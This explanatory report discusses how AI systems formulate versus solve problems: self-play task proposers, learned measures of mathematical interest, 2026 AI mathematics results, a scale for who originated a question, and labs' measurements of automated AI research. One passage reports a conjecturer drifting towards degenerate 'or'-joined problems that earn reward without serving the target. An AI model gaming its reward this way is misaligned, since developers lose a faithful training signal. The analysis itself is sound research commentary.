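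Models that matched more human ideas did not consistently produce higher-quality proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its overall rating was close to that of the human papers. Llama's proposals may have matched more often because they were vaguer, and a general statement of a problem fits more papers than a precise one.

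Proposals that matched no human paper received almost the same overall rating as those that matched one (37.9 against 39.2), but reviewers thought them less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). Zhong and colleagues interpret the unmatched proposals as weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is reasonable for the average proposal, but it is weak evidence about whether a few were excellent, because the sample contained only 48 unmatched proposals and exceptional ideas are rare among people too.

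### Problems that people have to agree on

All of these tests compare proposals with the opinions or choices of researchers. Within an organisation, the people affected by a problem may first have to agree on what it is. *When Humans and Large Language Models Collaborate, Problem-Finding Illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) divides problem finding within organisations into discovery (gathering information and spotting signs of trouble) and definition (narrowing these down to a precise statement).

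Sabbah and Li argue that language models are better suited to discovery than to defining the problem. A model can read far more customer comments than a team can, and it may spot patterns the team would miss. Defining the problem depends more on interpretation and on discussion between people with different interests. This difference resembles the gap in *IdeaTaste* between broad directions and concrete approaches, but Sabbah and Li offer a theoretical framework rather than a measurement. Their product example is an invented software company that is losing its users' attention.

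Sabbah and Li also suggest testing a problem definition before anyone designs a solution, by having a language model simulate how customers would respond to it. This test has the same weakness as an LLM judge, because the simulated customers may not react as real ones would. They accept that simulations can't replace feedback from real customers. But a company can often collect that feedback within weeks, so its formulations are easier to check than most research questions.

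## The training signal for solving and for formulating

Verifiable rewards have made solving easier to train than formulating. An automatic checker can grade a model's proof or program in seconds, and the model can try the same problem thousands of times.

It may take years to find out whether a question was a good one, and the judgment also depends on who takes the question up. Biologists mostly ignored Mendel's experiments for 34 years, though the experiments were just as good then as they were afterwards.

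The contrast is weaker outside mathematics and programming. Bisht and colleagues point out that calculating a new material's stability takes hours and gives only an approximate answer, and that making the material can take months. Training a model to solve problems in chemistry can therefore be slow too.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a model can approach a task in two ways, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time, and has to learn which is better from verdicts that are sometimes wrong. If a verdict is right with probability p, the measured gap between the two shrinks from 20 points to 20 × (2p − 1). The inputs in this table are invented.

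| | Proving theorems | Posing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time from attempt to verdict | 10 minutes | 5 years |
| Chance that the verdict is right | 99% | 70% |
| Gap that the model sees | 19.6 points | 8 points |
| Examples needed of each way of working | about 100 | about 600 |
| Rounds of learning in ten years | 525,600 | 2 |

(The numbers of examples give an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard significance test.)

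Here the noise means that posing questions needs six times as many examples, but the delay is a much bigger problem. A developer can avoid some of the delay by using existing verdicts, as Tong and colleagues did when they trained a judge on the citations of old papers. But those verdicts are on other people's questions, so if a model changes how it poses questions, the developer still has to wait five years to find out whether the change was an improvement.

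### Models that write their own problems

*Problem Learning* (Zhang, 2021) listed six parts of a machine-learning system: the problem, the data representation, the model, the measure of error used in training, the method of reducing that error, and the final evaluation. Experts still defined the problem, though researchers had found ways to automate parts of the other five. Zhang also argued that a machine choosing its own problems would need to learn to evaluate solutions to them.

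Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided the need for learned evaluation by using problems that a computer can check. They trained one language model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them:

1. The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
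3. The model then sees only part of the task. It may have to work out the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third type of task it has to write a program that fits some examples.
4. It makes several attempts, and Python checks them.
5. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and, separately, for proposing tasks at a useful level of difficulty.

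A coding model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way without any tasks written by people, raised its average score on maths and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. It had learned from a great deal of human text and code before this training began.

### What the proposer's reward selects for

The reward for proposing a task depends on s, the share of attempts at it that succeed:

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

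When the model attempts a task eight times, the reward for that task is 0.875 if one attempt succeeds, 0.5 if four succeed, and 0.125 if seven succeed. The reward is zero if none or all of the attempts succeed.

Zhao and colleagues say that this reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns more than four successes, but very hard tasks usually produce no successes and so earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

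| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The average peaks at a success rate of about 26%, which is sensible for training because a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves.

But the reward depends only on the success rate. Suppose one task uses a program that finds the shortest route through a network, and another uses a program that reverses a list, adds 17 to every third number and deletes the rest. If the model solves each task twice in eight attempts, each earns 0.75. A great unsolved problem earns zero, as does a task that is impossible because of a mistake. If the model improves and solves the route-finding task six times in eight, the reward for that task drops to 0.25, though finding short routes is as useful as before.

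It is also unclear how much the model learned about proposing tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4, when Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them. The score fell by 3.0 points when they stopped giving the proposer its earlier tasks, so in this system the variety of tasks mattered more than training the proposer.

### When difficulty is not enough

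*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied a similar idea to formal proofs. A model trained on a fixed set of theorems soon stops improving, because it rarely finds correct proofs of the ones it hasn't yet proved. Mathematicians keep making progress partly by inventing new conjectures and exercises, often variants of known results. The Self-play Theorem Prover likewise proposes new theorems, then tries to prove them and trains on the results.

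Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that conjecturers in such systems tend to drift towards theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that moves at random between related theorems can make its stock of proved theorems grow exponentially. This result covers only the number of theorems, not whether anyone would want them. They also propose a measure of diversity to steer the conjecturer towards a better range of theorems.

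In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy on 3,323 formal maths problems. For each problem the solver hasn't yet solved, a conjecturer writes a related but easier one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant the new problem is and how clearly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score much like the one in *Absolute Zero*.

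Removing parts of this system shows what each contributes. When the conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty and did not see the unsolved problems, it wrote many hard problems, but training on them was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When it saw the unsolved problems but had no guide, over 80% of its problems eventually became long statements that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The solver could prove more of these problems than of the guided ones, but it solved fewer of the problems it was meant to solve. Its projected long-run success rate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, but slightly larger than the 1.1% below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution.

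The guide's standards came from the researchers, who read the generated problems during a long trial run, identified flaws and told the guide to mark them down. Bailey and colleagues think harder targets would require a guide that learns, and suggest rewarding it for favouring problems that soon lead to a solution of the target. This reward would be an automatic training signal for part of formulation. It would measure whether a problem helps to solve the target, but somebody would still have to supply the target.

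Mathematics also makes the conjecturer's job easier, because a formal statement comes with its own test. Bailey and colleagues note that in programming, the conjecturer might also have to write the unit tests. To pose a problem for a robot, the conjecturer would need to provide a goal, a simulated environment and a way to score success. Writing the test is often the hardest part of turning an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one.

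### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

Other researchers have tried to learn a measure of interest instead of writing one by hand as Lenat did for AM. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions and conjectures using rules based on those of HR. A short piece of code scores each new idea, and the scores determine which ideas the program develops. A language model writes variations on this code, and the system keeps those that lead to the most discoveries in 60-second runs.

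Starting from basic arithmetic and choosing at random, the program found an average of 4.4 ideas on the researchers' target list. It found 8.6 with the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts built in few steps, and 22 to 24 with the best learned measures. The learned measures still gave too much weight to equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

A "discovery" here means finding one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. The system gets fast feedback only because mathematicians have already selected these targets. A valuable concept missing from the textbook would get no credit, so the experiment can't show whether the measure would identify one.

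*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) looked instead at which results mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of formal proofs. Contributors list the main results of each file, and Gangloff trained a simple model to predict them from features such as the length of the proof and how many areas of mathematics it draws on. Given a main result and another theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the main result higher 78% of the time. Adding how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the predictions.

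For definitions, features available at the start gave only 61%, while later use gave 68%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. If so, feedback on a new concept arrives later than feedback on a theorem, which is a reason to expect framing to be harder to train than stating results.

Even the figure for theorems overstates what a model could do with an open question, because many of the features come from the finished proof. In a separate test on ordinary maths papers, Gangloff tried to predict which results appeared in the introduction. Predictions based only on features of the statement were right in 53% of comparisons, barely better than guessing, and an LLM judge was right in 67%.

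### The pull towards what can be measured

If training works best where scores are quick and clear, research that relies on AI may move towards questions that have such scores. Bisht and colleagues call this a case of the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara. In this fallacy, people start by measuring what is easy to measure, then ignore what they can't measure, assume it is unimportant and finally deny that it exists.

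Their example is the search for a solid material to carry charge inside a battery. An AI system can generate candidates with almost any property a user specifies. The user might naturally choose conductivity when the real obstacle is that the material is unstable where it touches other parts of the battery, or is too hard to manufacture. A system told to maximise conductivity will not correct that target, however well it optimises.

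Bisht and colleagues cite *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that this already affects science. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

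Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that places papers with similar content close together in an abstract space, and compared how much of that space samples of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement between scientists. AI use was most concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while the areas' funding and earlier impact made almost no difference.

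These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Bisht and colleagues draw. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, which doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. The 4.63% gap is small, and some of it could arise because papers that use the same methods describe them in similar words. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, used in projects where people chose the questions. The study is therefore evidence about how scientists respond to a tool that needs data, and doesn't test how an AI system would choose questions.

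A young scientist who can triple her output by choosing a topic with a large dataset still has an incentive to do so, even if other topics matter more. Measurable problems can be important, as predicting protein shapes was, but the danger is that nobody checks whether a particular one is.

### Judging questions by trying them

The opposite view is that better solving will supply the feedback that formulation has lacked. A researcher who would need a year to attempt a question has to judge it in advance, but a system that can attempt one for a few dollars of computing can try a thousand and keep those that turn out well. *Absolute Zero* already works this way for difficulty, since it measures how hard a task is for the model only by having the model attempt it.

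*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a simple loop that generates conjectures and tries to prove them. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, although the conjectures were fairly natural ones to make.

A proof shows that a question was answerable, and a very short proof suggests that it was trivial, but neither shows that the question mattered. Fast solvers could, however, test in days rather than decades whether a new definition is fruitful, a quality that Kuhn thought scientists look for in a theory. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a solver can prove 100 theorems from a list of 1,000, and 130 once somebody adds a new definition. If repeated runs without the definition never get past 105, the definition is probably fruitful.

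Gangloff's results suggest that a test based on later use would work better for definitions than for theorems. Later use was the better guide to which definitions mathematicians value, so such a test could speed up feedback that now takes years. Gangloff similarly proposes that an exploring system should keep new definitions provisionally and see whether they prove useful. Use was a poor guide to which theorems mathematicians value, perhaps because many proofs rely on routine, uninteresting results.

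The test also depends on the list of 1,000 theorems, since a definition that opens up a new subject might help with none of them. Outside mathematics and programming, trying a question often requires an experiment. If each experiment takes three months in a laboratory, reasoning that uses little compute won't make it possible to try a thousand questions, though it could rule some out first.

### Solving that includes formulating

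Solving a hard problem also requires formulating smaller ones. Most people cannot prove a difficult theorem in one go, so they look for a special case or an intermediate result that would help. A poor choice can waste as much time as a poor research question.

Experiments by Bailey and colleagues give this argument some support. They identified 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts. A system that wrote easier, related problems for itself solved almost 10% of them after 8 million. This comparison overstates the system's advantage, because it had twice as many attempts and the baseline scored zero on these problems by definition. But the system also had a higher projected success rate than the baseline across all the problems, and a version that wrote unrelated problems did not, so the relevance of the problems was part of what made the solver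 better.

If so, developers who train models on harder and harder problems will also be training them to formulate, even if they don't intend to. A model that learns to find useful intermediate questions might apply some of that skill to choosing research questions. But an intermediate question can be judged by whether it helps solve the target problem. Bailey and colleagues took their target problems from a collection ranging from primary school to undergraduate level, and the system would have received the same rewards whether or not those problems were worth solving.

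## Solving and question-setting in mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Mathematics is a good place to see whether machines' ability to solve problems differs from their ability to formulate them. A proof checker or a few experts can often establish that a solution is correct, which leaves less room to argue about how well machines solve problems. It is harder to establish where the questions came from and whether a machine could have posed them.

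### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians, including Mohammed Abouzaid, Lauren Williams, Tamara Kolda and the 2014 Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer, set AI systems a test called First Proof. They explain in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* that each of them contributed a question from their own unpublished research. They had already worked out the answers and kept them encrypted until the test was over. They left out questions that involved pictures or needed more than five pages to answer, because models were known to be bad at both.

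ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think first had a single attempt at each question and struggled with many of them. One response answered a closely related but different question. Another response, to Kolda's question, was so confused that she rewrote the question with more explicit instructions. Other people then had a week to try the ten questions with their own AI systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved over half of them, with varying levels of autonomy.

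Williams divided mathematical research into three parts:

1. Find a big question that will guide the field.
2. Develop a framework for answering it, which includes dividing it into smaller questions.
3. Answer the smaller questions and prove that the answers are correct.

First Proof tested only the third part. Williams said this part was the easiest to measure, and that a model's big question or framework would be much harder to evaluate. Before submitting a question, an author had chosen a subject, broken it into pieces and picked a piece with a short answer. A model that solved all ten questions would not have shown that it could do any of this earlier work.

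### Results from May to October

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample, arrangements of points with more of these pairs than the conjecture allows.

Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI had already helped to solve some of them. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from existing literature.

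In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, discusses two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). One solution was the first example of a "non-sofic" group. Mathematicians use groups to study symmetry, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic.

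The other was about colouring. Suppose you join every pair of points in a set with a line and give each line one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. Six points are enough for two colours, and 17 for three. The new proof shows that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. He treats both results, and the unit-distance counterexample, as established.

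Mathematicians had posed all of these questions, and in September they also supplied OpenAI's next target. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a cryptic post by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, led people at OpenAI to believe that Anthropic had solved one. The next day OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing to work on a set of problems. A week later it announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says the solved version had an outside force acting on the fluid. A prize list and a rumour about a competitor seem to have influenced OpenAI's choice more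 than anyone's judgement about which question in fluid dynamics would be most fruitful.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model. They covered 372 sets of problems, according to *人工智能批量解题?* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026). These included the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The best-known problems in the collection came from mathematicians. A company that attempts hundreds of known problems at once also doesn't need to judge in advance which are promising, because it can announce only the ones it solves.

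Some of these manuscripts were checked more thoroughly than others. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examined two of them, both about how much information survives a noisy channel. One was supported by a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The other was a proof of the full Hellinger conjecture, and they found no report that a person or a computer had checked all of it.

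### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeros of a function encoding the positions of the prime numbers all lie on a single line, apart from those at the negative even integers. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the next day, certifies the proof on four grounds:

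- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in the Mathlib library.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, some written by other people in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The vetted statement matters because a computer can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians had written and examined a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof appeared. If a machine had just invented the question, somebody would first have to decide whether the formal version captured what was interesting about it.

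Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines by 25 November. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page account of the central argument that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published on 2 December. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understood the proof, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

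Alpöge chose the question. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he spent years learning techniques that might help. He also chose the starting point, a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. In Alpöge's account, which Hindustan Times summarises, he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude determined the length of the chain. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge has not published his prompts, so outsiders can't tell exactly who suggested what.

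Work on the proof took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb. On the day Alpöge announced it, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI.

### Three levels of AI involvement

Tian and Narayanan propose a scale for recording who originated a question:

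- **F-0, human-formulated:** a person gives the AI a target that is specific enough for it to start looking for a solution.
- **F-1, AI-refined:** a person supplies a field, a broad aim or an initial question, and the AI proposes a smaller problem, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- **F-2, AI-originated:** with only broad guidance about the field, the AI identifies a question and explains why it is new and significant, before anyone selects it for further work.

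Restating a person's problem, producing a close variant of it, or adding a justification afterwards does not count as F-2. The problem's age and difficulty don't affect the level.

The table applies the scale to the main results of 2026.

| Result | Who posed the question | State of checking | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof (February) | The test's authors | The authors already had answers | F-0 |
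| Unit-distance counterexample (May) | Erdős | Gowers treats it as established | F-0 |
| OpenAI's ten problems (August) | Mathematicians | Gowers treats the two he discusses as established | F-0 |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | Mathematicians, for the best-known problems | Uneven | F-0 for known conjectures |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Riemann; Alpöge chose to attempt it | Checked in Lean; human accounts still in progress | F-0 |

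Claude (2026), a paper on the Riemann zeta function dated 10 August, lists the model Claude as its author and credits it with the whole argument. Even so, the paper notes that "Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation."

The Riemann proof is the hardest to classify. If Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain changed the course of the research, the work might count as F-1. But Alpöge was already looking for a chain of this kind, and the target stayed the same, so F-0 fits better. The scale works well for a project's main question but less well for the many smaller ones that come up along the way.

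Tian and Narayanan applied their scale to 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They found most of them by searching for preprints posted before 25 October 2026. All 24 were F-0, but they varied widely in most other respects. Some researchers reported only that a model had found a counterexample, others described a long exchange with a model, and a few ran groups of agents that developed arguments and reviewed one another's work.

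This is the most direct evidence about who sets the questions, but it has several weaknesses. Tian and Narayanan call their cases illustrative rather than exhaustive, and one of the 24 is Tian's own paper. They relied mostly on what researchers disclosed. In 11 cases they couldn't tell how the people and the AI had worked together, but they still rated the question F-0. That rating is safe for a conjecture with a published history but less safe for smaller questions, since a researcher who got a project idea from a chatbot might not mention it. Tian and Narayanan raise this concern too.

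Some of their cases also come close to F-1. Vincent Tan disclosed that AI systems had helped him formulate intermediate lemmas for two papers on channels that several senders share. In Tian's own project, GPT-6 Astra proposed an argument based on shortened codes. Both are F-0 because a person had fixed the main question, but a stricter record of each step would probably have shown that AI posed some of the smaller questions within the solutions.

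### The mathematicians' positions

In February Hairer told a student who feared becoming useless that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He accepted that language models were good at solving made-up problems, but said he had seen no plausible example of one producing a genuinely new idea or concept. Results since then make his view of their problem-solving look far too modest. They are weaker evidence against his claim about new ideas, because a counterexample to a known conjecture can be very hard to find and still introduce no new concept.

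Gowers noticed in August that almost all the most famous problems models had solved called for an example or counterexample. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly sorted the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for finding examples. He thought they benefit from broad mathematical knowledge and the ability to make many attempts quickly. These advantages suit some ways of finding an example, such as checking standard ones or choosing one at random. Other ways depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. For example, a mathematician may make a guess, work out why it fails, and use the reason to make a better one. Gowers called this judgement a "nose" and thought it lets people ignore most of the possible paths through a problem.

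Gowers's evidence that models lack this ability comes from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. When the model failed to solve an open problem, its answer was often that it had reduced the problem to a narrower, more precise question. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. These narrower questions are themselves formulations, so the model he described produced formulations readily, but they were poor ones. He presents this only as his impression of one model.

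Gowers also gives a reason to doubt that scaling alone will give models a nose for promising paths. People work slowly, so they have to drop unpromising paths early. A model with broad knowledge and a lot of computing power can follow many of them, so it has less need to learn which to drop. If he is right, a system could become an excellent solver while its intermediate questions stayed mediocre. He suggests penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends, to see whether they develop a better nose.

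He expects models to overcome this limitation, probably quite soon, and says he would be confident they had done so if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution used a method completely unlike anything he had considered and led to a burst of new work. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised other coverage for turning this careful position into plain scepticism.

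The Riemann proof came three months later. It breaks the pattern Gowers noticed, since it proves a general statement without depending on finding an example. It is unclear whether it passes his cap-set test. Alpöge chose the approach, and mathematicians are still working out which ideas in the proof are new and whether they will be useful elsewhere.

In September, 25 Fields medallists issued a joint statement warning of a serious misalignment between AI companies and mathematicians. According to a summary by Cai Yunfeng, a researcher in Beijing, for 北京日报, the companies use difficult problems to measure what their models can do, whereas mathematicians want new understanding as well as answers. The same article gives an example from Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and about two thousand years later Euler proved it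 again using infinite series. Although the theorem was already known, Euler's proof opened up a new branch of number theory.

The medallists object to what companies choose to pursue, which doesn't imply that models can't pose good questions. Cai went further, saying that AI can propose conjectures but may not be able to judge which are worth studying.

Expert expectations can quickly become outdated. Hindustan Times reports that in October Terence Tao thought people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge announced his proof the following month. That is a reason for some suspicion of forecasts that machines will be slow to learn to formulate problems, though a bad forecast about solving doesn't show that formulation will come as quickly. Tao also worries that easy solutions will weaken researchers' sense of which questions are valuable, a concern that becomes more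 pressing if solving improves faster than he expected.

### Claims of research taste

The laboratories reportedly plan to show that their newest systems have early signs of research taste in mathematics, as well as skill at solving problems. This report comes from an essay quoted in October by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon. According to the essay, OpenAI intended to say that an internal model called "Bel" could start from one problem in a mathematician's area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme.

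This is a second-hand account of what OpenAI was expected to say, so it is weak evidence of what the model can do. Even if the account is accurate, the test would not reach F-2, because a mathematician would have supplied the first problem and, through earlier work, the programme around it. Some of the related problems might be important enough for F-1, but others would be the close variants that Tian and Narayanan exclude.

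Working through every problem in a research programme would not be a good test of taste either. Taste is useful because researchers have to leave most questions alone, and a model that tries everything avoids that choice. It would be more convincing if a model picked three of the problems in advance and explained why the rest could wait, and those three then turned out to matter most.

Alpöge used the word "taste" too, when he praised OpenAI's earlier work in mathematics. He was complimenting the people who had chosen the problems.

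### Inability, or no request?

Almost no important questions on record originated with an AI. Models may be unable to produce them, or it may be that hardly anyone has asked them to. First Proof deliberately left out question-finding. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student and had no reason to ask Claude for a different problem. A company that wants to impress customers or investors gains more from solving a 167-year-old problem than from posing one nobody has heard of.

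If a model had posed a good question, it would also be hard to recognize so soon. A solution to a famous problem is news at once because mathematicians have spent decades establishing that the problem matters. A question posed in May 2026 has no such history, whoever posed it. A machine's new questions would compare poorly with the Riemann hypothesis, but so would most questions that human mathematicians posed in 2026, because it is one of the most successful formulations in the history of mathematics.

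However, the lack of requests can't explain everything, because some people did ask. The differential geometry problems that Chen and Jiang collected and the studies that Fujimura's agent chose for itself arguably meet the definition of F-2. They show that models can originate questions, but both sets got lukewarm assessments. GPT-5.6 Pro also gave Gowers new questions he hadn't asked for, and they led nowhere.

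This is some evidence of a weakness, at least in the tested models, but it doesn't settle whether the strongest systems share it. Chen and Jiang used models from the GPT-5 family, while OpenAI's manuscripts and Alpöge's proof came from work with internal models. The internal models are stronger solvers, so they could probably discard more of their own trivial questions.

Abouzaid said that mathematicians value a solved problem partly for the questions it raises, and can be disappointed when an answer closes off a subject. That suggests a way to compare the questions that models and specialists pose. Researchers could give a strong model and a group of specialists the same new theorem, ask both what to investigate next, and have equally capable solvers work on both lists without knowing who wrote which. After a year or two, they could compare how many questions from each list had led to work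 that other mathematicians took up. They could start with the Riemann proof, since even its discoverer is still learning what it contains.

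## Who sets the questions in automated AI research

Mathematicians have long lists of open problems that they agree are important, but AI research has fewer problems already laid out for it. A laboratory training a new model has to keep deciding which faults to investigate, which ideas to test and which results to build on. OpenAI and Anthropic now use their own models for much of this research, and in September 2026 both published figures on how much of it the models do.

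### What the laboratories report

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system does not choose the tasks, and OpenAI's staff still set the company's priorities, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and make the decisions about deploying new systems.

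OpenAI also classified what its researchers use coding agents for, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' text. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, because decisions take few words. If an agent chose a question in one sentence and then wrote ten thousand lines of code to answer it, planning would still be a tiny fraction of its output.

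Agents also needed help with tasks that researchers had already set. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't separate help with the goal from help with the code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses another Epoch AI scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of its levels:

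- AL0: AI plays no part in the work.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no human in the loop. It can identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

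"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where the person leading a research project has usually helped to choose it. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run became unstable and fix it, and Claude does most of the work, the task counts as AL4, even though the researcher noticed the problem and decided it deserved attention. Claude would probably have to pose some smaller questions itself, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how many or how good they were.

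The absence of AL5 work is not evidence that Claude never finds problems, because AL5 requires both identifying a problem and deploying a solution unsupervised. A model that regularly identified excellent problems but needed permission to act on them would not reach that level.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The records may also omit where an idea came from, for example if two researchers thought of it over lunch.

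Another of Anthropic's measurements, which comes closer to question-setting, compared the next step a model proposed during a research session with the one a human researcher had chosen. According to gentic.news, which summarised Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is a second-hand account of a company's own figures, which would overstate the model's ability if the sample included many sessions in which the researcher had gone wrong. If the figures are roughly right, models can already match researchers at choosing the next step in a project that somebody has already chosen. According to the same summary, humans still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

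### An outside assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

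Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, broadly agreed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

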